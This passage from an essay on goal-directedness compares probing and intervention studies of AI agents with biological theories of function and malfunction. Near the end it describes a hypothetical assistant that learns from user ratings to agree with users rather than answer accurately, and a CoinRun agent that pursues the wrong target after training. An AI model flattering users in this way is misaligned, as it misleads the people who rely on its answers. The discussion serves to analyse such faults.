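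This shows very little about activations, which they didn't test. It also can't show that the weights contain no information about the task, because the weights determine what a network does. Anyone who fed a few suitable points into one of the networks could probably have worked out which task it had learned. The classifiers failed to decode that information from the weights. Sorting points into two groups also isn't much like pursuing a goal as circumstances change.

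Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the maze-solving agent built on GPT-OSS-20B to classify each square of the maze as a wall, an open space, the agent's position or the goal. In mazes eleven squares wide, a small neural network classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe. The neural network located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but was much worse at finding walls. The model therefore seems to hold a rough map that is most reliable about what matters for the task.

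A different probe decoded the agent's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from just after the model had reasoned about the maze, it got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using activations from just before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the probes were decoding a plan from the activations and not solving the maze themselves.

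A probe can nevertheless find information that the model never uses. A biologist could predict which moths survive from the length of their tongues, as long as tongue length correlates with the dark wings that protect them. Similarly, a model's activations might record where the goal is while something else determines the model's moves.

### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

Psychologists have a test for whether an animal is pursuing a goal or following a habit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes it for a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenters move the water, and if the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, they take this as evidence that it had represented a goal. A more direct test would leave the maze unchanged and alter the state in the rat that supposedly represents the goal.

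Such a test needs controls, because almost any damage to a network will change what it does. Suppose an agent reliably fetches the coin in mazes that contain both a coin and a key, and researchers think they have found the state that makes it do so. They edit the state and run the agent in a hundred new mazes, with both objects in new places each time. The invented numbers below illustrate what the researchers should look for.

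| Change to the agent | Fetches the coin | Fetches the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 3 |
| Random edit of the same size | 93 | 4 |
| Edit that damages the agent | 20 | 5 |
| Edit that redirects the agent | 6 | 90 |

Only the last row would be good evidence that the researchers had changed the agent's goal, because there the agent is as capable as before but uses its ability to reach something else. It matters that the objects move between mazes. If the agent always went to the square where the key had been in the first maze, the edit would have given it a fixed destination rather than a new kind of goal.

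The best evidence so far that resembles the last row comes from very small goals. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that a representation of "rabbit" was active in Claude before it wrote its line about the carrot. When they suppressed the representation, the line ended on "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "green". The earlier words changed to suit the new ending, which is what we would expect if the representation were guiding the line and not just supplying its last word.

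Other experiments have redirected agents in games. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, Bush and colleagues (2025) found internal representations of an agent's plans and could make it take a different route by editing them. This is evidence that plans cause moves, but the puzzle's overall aim stayed the same. Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse towards cheese. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly steer the mouse to places without cheese by altering them. This may have given the mouse a new goal, or its goal may still have been cheese and the changes only affected where the network located it.

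Arghal and colleagues' own intervention has the same ambiguity. They made pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal square, and kept the pairs in which the model moved correctly in both mazes and no move was best in both. They then copied the model's internal states from one maze into its processing of the other. Copying them at a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Copying them at every layer at once, either at the symbols for the maze or just before the answer, did change the move. In 144 control runs, where the right move was the same in both mazes, the model's move stayed the same.

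The failure at single layers doesn't show that the map has no effect on behaviour, because the relevant information may be spread across many layers. The success at all layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing everything the model has computed about a maze is much like showing it another maze. In both cases, the researchers changed where the goal square seemed to be, but not whether the model was trying to reach it. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link between the internal states and behaviour as an open question.

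*ManipScope* (2026) shows why the direction of a change matters. In one exploratory experiment on systems that control robots, the researchers replaced a system's internal forecast with one from a run that had a different target object. If the forecast represented the robot's goal, the robot's planned movement should have shifted towards the new target. In the two comparisons that allowed a clear test, the relative preference moved about 4.4 millimetres the other way. Both comparisons started from the same arrangement of objects, so they don't show that such forecasts never influence a robot's goal. But someone who checked only whether the robot's movements changed could have mistaken the result for a success.

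Even if the edit succeeded completely, a statisticalist could object that it changed some numbers in a network, that those numbers caused the new behaviour, and that "the goal" may be only our name for them. This is the dormitive virtue objection again, and Sober's reply to Rosenberg also applies here. If edits to two different networks both turned coin-fetchers into key-fetchers, we would learn something from "they now have the goal of fetching the key" that we would not learn from a list of each network's altered numbers.

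## Does a system's history matter as well as its present disposition?

Suppose one agent learned in training to fetch keys. Another learned to fetch coins, but researchers then edited it to fetch keys, and it now behaves exactly like the first agent in every maze. On a dispositional definition, the two agents have the same goal, even though only the first was ever rewarded for fetching keys. Philosophers of biology have long disagreed about whether such a difference in history matters, usually in debates about functions. They ask, for example, whether the function of a heart depends on what earlier hearts did or on what this heart would do now.

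### Functions as propensities

A trait can have a function that it never performs. Bigelow and Pargetter give the example of a bee's sting, which most bees never use. History-based theories of function, also known as etiological or selected-effect theories, explain this by defining a trait's function as the effect that led natural selection to favour it. An unused sting still has the function of defence, because bees have stings today as a result of stings having defended earlier bees. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, describes the selected-effect theory as one of the most established accounts of biological function.

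Bigelow and Pargetter thought that defining a trait's function as the effect that helped it to persist repeated the mistake behind the tautology problem, because biologists then can't explain why the trait persisted by citing its function. Like Mills and Beatty, they used a propensity in their definition instead. A trait has a function, they proposed, when it "confers a survival-enhancing propensity on a creature that possesses it". Sweating has the function of cooling an animal because it would improve the animal's chances of survival in hot weather, even if the weather never turns hot.

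Bigelow and Pargetter supported their definition with cases of luck. A useless trait could persist through a long run of flukes, and this has probably happened in the long history of life. Nobody would say that such a trait had a function, so function depends on whether a trait improves its bearers' chances. A helpful new mutation does this from the start, so on their theory it has a function at once, whereas on a history-based theory it acquires one only after selection has favoured it.

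Bigelow and Pargetter also imagined a world exactly like ours that formed by chance five minutes ago. Its animals would have hearts that pump blood, but a history-based theory implies that pumping isn't their function, because there has been no time for natural selection. Bigelow and Pargetter found this implausible. They admitted that arguments of this kind can end in a clash of intuitions, and relied more on the argument that a propensity can help cause an animal to survive, whereas the mere fact that a trait has a certain origin seems to cause very little.

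By-products are a problem for Bigelow and Pargetter's definition. Doctors listen to heartbeats to diagnose disease, so the sound now improves people's chances of survival, but its function surely isn't to alert doctors. They replied that the sound is an unavoidable result of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone, and suggested that a more careful definition might exclude such automatic benefits. But that definition would have to depend on whether a trait's benefit helps to keep the trait in existence, which brings it closer to the theory they were rejecting.

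### Why the trait is there

In *Function, fitness and disposition*, the philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued that Bigelow and Pargetter's account doesn't address why a trait exists, the question history-based theories were meant to answer. Biologists often cite a trait's function to explain why it exists. Larry Wright captured this in a two-part formula in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. A present disposition can satisfy the first part, but it doesn't explain how the trait came to be there.

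Mitchell illustrated the difference with primates, whose males are often larger than the females. Darwin thought large males won more fights over mates. A later hypothesis was that the size difference allowed the sexes to eat different foods. In 1977 the biologists Clutton-Brock and Harvey tested the two hypotheses by comparing species. If food was the reason, the difference should appear in monogamous species, where males and females feed together. If fighting was the reason, it should appear in polygamous species, where one male may win a whole group of females and another none. It appeared in the polygamous species, as Darwin's hypothesis predicted.

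On Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, the function of large size explains why a large male has more offspring than a small one, whereas on a history-based theory it explains why the males of the species are large. Mitchell concluded that the two theories serve different purposes and don't compete. This seems right, and the example also weakens the charge that history-based functions can't explain anything. The claim that males are large because size won fights could have been false, and the comparison of species tested it.

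Mitchell's reply to the five-minute-old world is less convincing. Monarch and Viceroy butterflies have almost identical bright markings, and birds avoid both. Mitchell held that the markings have different functions, because the Monarch's evolved to warn birds of its bad taste and the Viceroy's evolved to deceive birds into expecting the same taste. But if only the Monarch tastes bad, as Mitchell says, the butterflies also differ now. Someone who relies on present dispositions can distinguish the warning from the deception by what would happen if a bird bit each butterfly.

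### A heart that cannot pump

Malfunction is a more serious difficulty. A heart that has been too diseased to pump since birth has no propensity to pump, so on Bigelow and Pargetter's definition it seems to have no function either, and it is hard to say what it is failing to do. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, treats malfunction as a test for theories of function, which must allow that a trait can operate and still malfunction.

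History-based theories pass this test fairly easily. Mitchell, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, distinguishes the heart as a type from individual hearts. An organ belongs to the type because of its historical connection with earlier hearts, and the type has the function of pumping because pumping is why hearts exist. A diseased heart still belongs to the type, so it has the function of pumping even if it can't pump.

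Defenders of a dispositional account can answer part of this objection. Bigelow and Pargetter define functions relative to a natural habitat, and they count a healthy body as an organ's natural habitat. A sound heart therefore keeps its function in a patient whose other organs are failing, because it would help the patient survive if those organs worked. This doesn't help when the heart itself is diseased. A defender could add that hearts usually have the propensity to pump, but that would no longer be true if an epidemic damaged nearly everyone's heart, and doctors would still call the hearts diseased.

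The defender could also compare the heart with what the patient needs, but need alone doesn't show that a heart is malfunctioning. The patient would probably live longer with a heart that pumped, which is a fact about the present and reason enough for a surgeon to operate. A spare heart might also prolong someone's life, though, and nobody thinks having only one is a malfunction. To explain the difference between the two cases, we need some standard for what a body ought to have.

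Fitness doesn't require such a standard. A sterile mule has a fitness of zero, and biologists don't have to say that it should be higher. Mills and Beatty could therefore define fitness as a propensity without explaining what counts as falling short. Anyone who defines functions or goals as propensities has to explain that separately.

Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, reaches a similar conclusion about machines. If something doesn't dissolve in water, we normally conclude that it isn't soluble. But if a copying machine produces no copies when someone follows the manual, we don't conclude that it isn't a copying machine, because the paper may have jammed. And while anything that dissolves in water is soluble, an office that produces copies of documents as a by-product of its work isn't a copying machine.

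Solubility is a little more complicated than this, since sugar won't dissolve in water already saturated with it. But we attribute this to the water, and it would make no sense to say that the sugar was malfunctioning. Kroes's contrast therefore holds despite the difficulties about antidotes.

The standard for a machine doesn't always come from its history. The philosopher Beth Preston argued that an object can malfunction only if it has the right kind of past, so a car tyre hung from a tree has no standard to meet as a swing. Kroes replied that the tyre can still be a good or a bad swing. This is a fair reply, because the people who use the tyre can set a standard today, whatever its makers had in mind.

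### Mistakes without malfunctions

A system can also go wrong when all its parts are working properly. A fly that enters a Venus flytrap because the plant smells of food may be healthy. In *Biological Mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues argue that the capacity to make mistakes distinguishes living things from atoms and inorganic molecules, which behave as physical laws require. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to goal-directedness. They hold that goal-directed action has to happen at the right time, in the right place and to the right degree, and can go wrong in any of these ways.

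Their explanation is that organisms respond to markers. A marker is something physical that accompanies an object or event reliably enough for an organism to use it in pursuing a goal. Blood platelets, for example, start to form a clot when they meet a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that they encounter when a blood vessel is damaged. They can't detect the injury itself. Similarly, a full stomach is one of the signals that stop an animal eating. If the animal kept eating until its tissues had enough nutrients, it would eat far too much, because food takes hours to reach them.

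A marker can be present without the thing it usually indicates. The same amino acids can occur on a fatty deposit in an artery where there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery. The platelets have responded as they always do, but at the wrong place and time. Organisms can also learn to respond differently to a marker. The worm *C. elegans* approaches some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but avoids the smell after a bad experience.

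In 1984, Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a difficult case for behavioural definitions. In autoimmune disease, the immune system persistently attacks the body's own cells, so a definition like Nagel's seems to imply that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the immune system's goal is still to destroy infections, and that it attacks the body's cells because it can't distinguish their markers from those of an infection.

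This reply assumes the goal is to destroy infections rather than whatever carries the marker. The immune system's behaviour fits both descriptions. Hill and colleagues can justify their choice because they start from goals an organism must achieve to survive, such as fighting infection and getting enough food. Like biologists who measure fitness, they know what to look for before they observe the behaviour.

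We have no similar way to determine the CoinRun agent's goal. During training, the wall at the right-hand end reliably marked where the coin was. When the agent ran to the wall in levels where the coin was somewhere else, it made a mistake if its goal was the coin, but not if its goal was the right-hand end. The agent doesn't need coins to survive, so we can't use its needs to choose between these descriptions.

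Some systems may contain a standard of their own. A young male zebra finch practises copying his father's song thousands of times. Hill and colleagues describe recordings in which certain neurons became more active when an attempt came closer to the father's version. An attempt can therefore fall short of the bird's own standard before any female hears it. If researchers found a similar comparison inside an AI agent, they would have evidence that some of its actions were mistakes by its own standard, even if they knew nothing about its training.

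### Do goals come from natural selection?

Some biologists think that natural selection supplies the goals of living things and that there is nothing else to explain. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that biological agency, the supposed capacity of all organisms to act for goals of their own, is "a concept without a research program". Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports DiFrisco's view that goal-directedness is an adaptation and that the goal of a behaviour is the aspect of fitness it serves. Saying that an organism did something "because of its agency" would then explain no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". DiFrisco adds that we can't test whether organisms devise their own goals unless they can report on their mental states.

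Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticised, replies that they misunderstood the proposal. By agency, Sultan and her co-authors mean an organism's capacity to regulate its own structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets, without conscious desire. She considers the claim that agency is widespread to be testable. DiFrisco already accepts that an organism's mechanisms can take account of context and conflicting signals, so part of the disagreement is about whether "agency" is a helpful name for this ability.

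Natural selection doesn't fully explain what an organism is doing now. As the Quanta essay points out, a hare doesn't have the goal of escaping a particular fox until the fox appears. Selection can explain why hares flee from foxes in general, but to predict which way a particular hare will run, we need to know its present state and surroundings.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position between the two camps. They first test whether something is a candidate for having goals by asking whether it could maintain itself and reproduce if someone moved it to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms and many cells within a body pass. An organ generally fails, because a surgeon would have to reconnect it in the right way. They then ask separately whether explaining something by a goal is useful. Such explanations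 can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest hypotheses, but they may leave out important details.

In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha addresses the more basic question of whether statements about goals are literally true, and gives different answers in three contexts. The first concerns the processes that Nagel and others called goal-directed, from the growth of an embryo to the migration of salmon. Okasha doubts that these have much in common, and suspects that people group them because each resembles deliberate action. They would form a real kind only if they shared some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the end state.

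In the second context, researchers ask whether animals act on states like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks that some animals probably do, but also that appearances can mislead. Portia spiders seem to plan detours around obstacles when hunting, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

The third context is evolutionary explanation, as when a biologist says that female rats kill malformed pups because they don't want to waste resources. Okasha regards this as a useful metaphor, as long as all the animal's traits serve a single end. The metaphor fails when a liver fluke infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass every evening and cling to the top, where a sheep may eat it. The climb serves the parasite, so we can't explain it by what the ant "wants".

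Okasha also discusses Wright's example of a behaviour whose goal differs from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright took to be their goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. Either way, selection favoured the movement because of something that normally goes with light. This is a difficulty for DiFrisco's view. If the goal is to avoid predators, we might expect the plankton to avoid them under a lamp too, but if it is a certain level of light, we would expect them to follow the light even towards danger.

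### Rewards, intentions and tendencies

Similarly, what an AI model's training rewarded, what its makers intended and what it now tends to do may all be different. In cases of goal misgeneralisation such as CoinRun, the model tends to do something other than what training rewarded. Training can also reward something the makers didn't intend. Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives accurate answers, and trains it on ratings from users. The users can't check most answers and give higher ratings to those they already agree with, so the assistant learns to agree with them.

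| Practical question | What we need to know | Answer for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do next? | Its present tendency | Agree with the user |
| Is this a fault? | What its makers or users want from it | Yes, if they want accuracy |
| How did this come about? | What happened in training | Agreement earned higher ratings |

To predict the assistant's behaviour, we need to know its present disposition and the circumstances it will meet. If a random number generator produced a model with exactly the same weights, that model would agree with users just as often, even though it had never received a rating. This case parallels the five-minute-old world, and the dispositional view is clearly right about prediction.

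Training history is still useful evidence, because nobody can test a model in every situation. A researcher who knows that the coin was always at the right-hand end in training has good reason to test the agent with the coin somewhere else. If we already knew what the agent would do in every situation, its history wouldn't improve our predictions.

We need a standard to call the behaviour a fault, and the training reward is a poor one, because the assistant works perfectly when judged by its ratings. The company wanted accuracy, so it can call the assistant faulty. Other users can apply other standards, as with the tyre. A novelist who downloads the same model to write dialogue for a flatterer may be delighted with it. The company and the novelist can agree completely about the model's disposition and history and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

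We do need the history to explain how the behaviour came about, and showing that the behaviour benefits someone isn't enough. Mitchell describes how anthropologists once explained a cycle of warfare among the Maring people of Papua New Guinea partly by its benefits, such as the land the victors took. One of them, Andrew Vayda, later rejected this reasoning. The benefit explains the warfare only if some mechanism connects them, for example if people went to war because they were short of land. Similarly, an assistant that flatters its users may keep them subscribed, but this doesn't show that it flatters them for that reason. The company could test whether the ratings explain the flattery by training another copy on ratings from people who had checked the answers.

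Training differs somewhat from natural selection. Mitchell's version of the history-based theory requires selection among alternatives and some form of reproduction, whereas training often adjusts a single network many times. Wright's looser formula fits better, because the CoinRun agent runs to the right because doing so used to get it coins. On that formula, the function of running to the right is to get the coin, even though the agent now tends to run past it. A developer who wants to correct the agent can use both facts, since the tendency shows what has to change and the history suggests varying the coin's position.

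The relevant history may also include events after training. The edited agent fetches keys because researchers altered its internal state, so searching its training records for rewards that favoured keys would not explain this behaviour.
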